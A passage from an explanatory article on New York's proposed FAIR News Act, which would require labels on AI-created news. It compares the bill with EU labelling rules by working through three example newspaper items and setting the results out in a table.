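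The FAIR News Act is narrower in one respect, since it would require a notice only on items that AI substantially created. That addresses part of Hochul's complaint about context. But the bill also covers entertainment programming, so her point about artistic content still applies, and requiring a notice on a newspaper article raises a more serious free-speech problem than requiring a warning beside a chatbot. We can't infer much from the large majorities in its favour, because the accuracy bill also passed almost unanimously.

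Hochul has been willing to regulate AI. In December 2025 she signed the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, PYMNTS reports. She could sign the FAIR News Act in return for the legislature's promise to change it the following year, an arrangement New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. Clark counted at least five in the November batch. An amendment to the FAIR News Act could define "substantially", or replace the copyright exemption with one for articles that an editor has checked. If she signs the bill on the last day, it will take effect on 1 March 2027.

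### Three items under both laws

Suppose a newspaper with readers in both New York and the EU publishes three items about the city council.

The first is the headline "Residents have until March to save Elm Street library". AI suggested it, and an editor picked it and confirmed the deadline in the minutes. In the EU it needs no label, because the editor checked the substance and the publisher is responsible for it. In New York the result depends on whether the headline is judged as part of the article or on its own. A nine-word AI headline doesn't make a 900-word article written by a person "substantially" AI-created, so the newspaper wouldn't have to label the article. But if the headline is sent alone as a phone alert, AI composed the whole item. The copyright exemption doesn't apply, because American copyright doesn't protect titles and short phrases, whoever writes them. Read strictly,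 the bill would require the alert to carry a label, which would be nearly as long as the headline.

Software composed the second, an article about the vote, from the reporter's notes. An editor compared every fact and quote with the recording and corrected two mistakes. The EU would require no label. New York would require one unless enough of the reporter's own wording survives from the notes, because AI substantially composed the article and correcting mistakes isn't authorship. If the editor had also rewritten the opening, the newspaper could argue that the whole article was eligible for copyright.

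The third is a 120-word brief about higher parking charges that software wrote and published. The EU requires a label at the start because parking charges are a matter of local government and nobody checked the text. New York requires one too, because a person who only typed a prompt isn't the author.

| Item | EU | New York, if any human authorship exempts the whole article | New York, if only the human part is exempt |
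|---|---|---|---|
| AI headline that an editor checked, above a human-written article | No label | No label | No label |
| The same headline sent alone as a phone alert | No label | Label, on a strict reading | Label, on a strict reading |
| Machine-drafted article, facts corrected by an editor | No label | Probably a label | Label |
| Machine-drafted article, facts corrected and opening rewritten | No label | No label | Label |
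| AI brief that nobody read | Label | Label | Label |

Small changes to these cases would change some of the answers. If the editor only skims the machine-drafted article for typing errors, the EU requires a label too. If the brief reports last night's lottery numbers instead of parking charges, the EU probably doesn't require a label, but New York still does. If an editor reads the brief and checks the charges against the council's website, the newspaper can publish it unchanged in the EU without a label. New York still requires one, because the editor hasn't written any of the brief.
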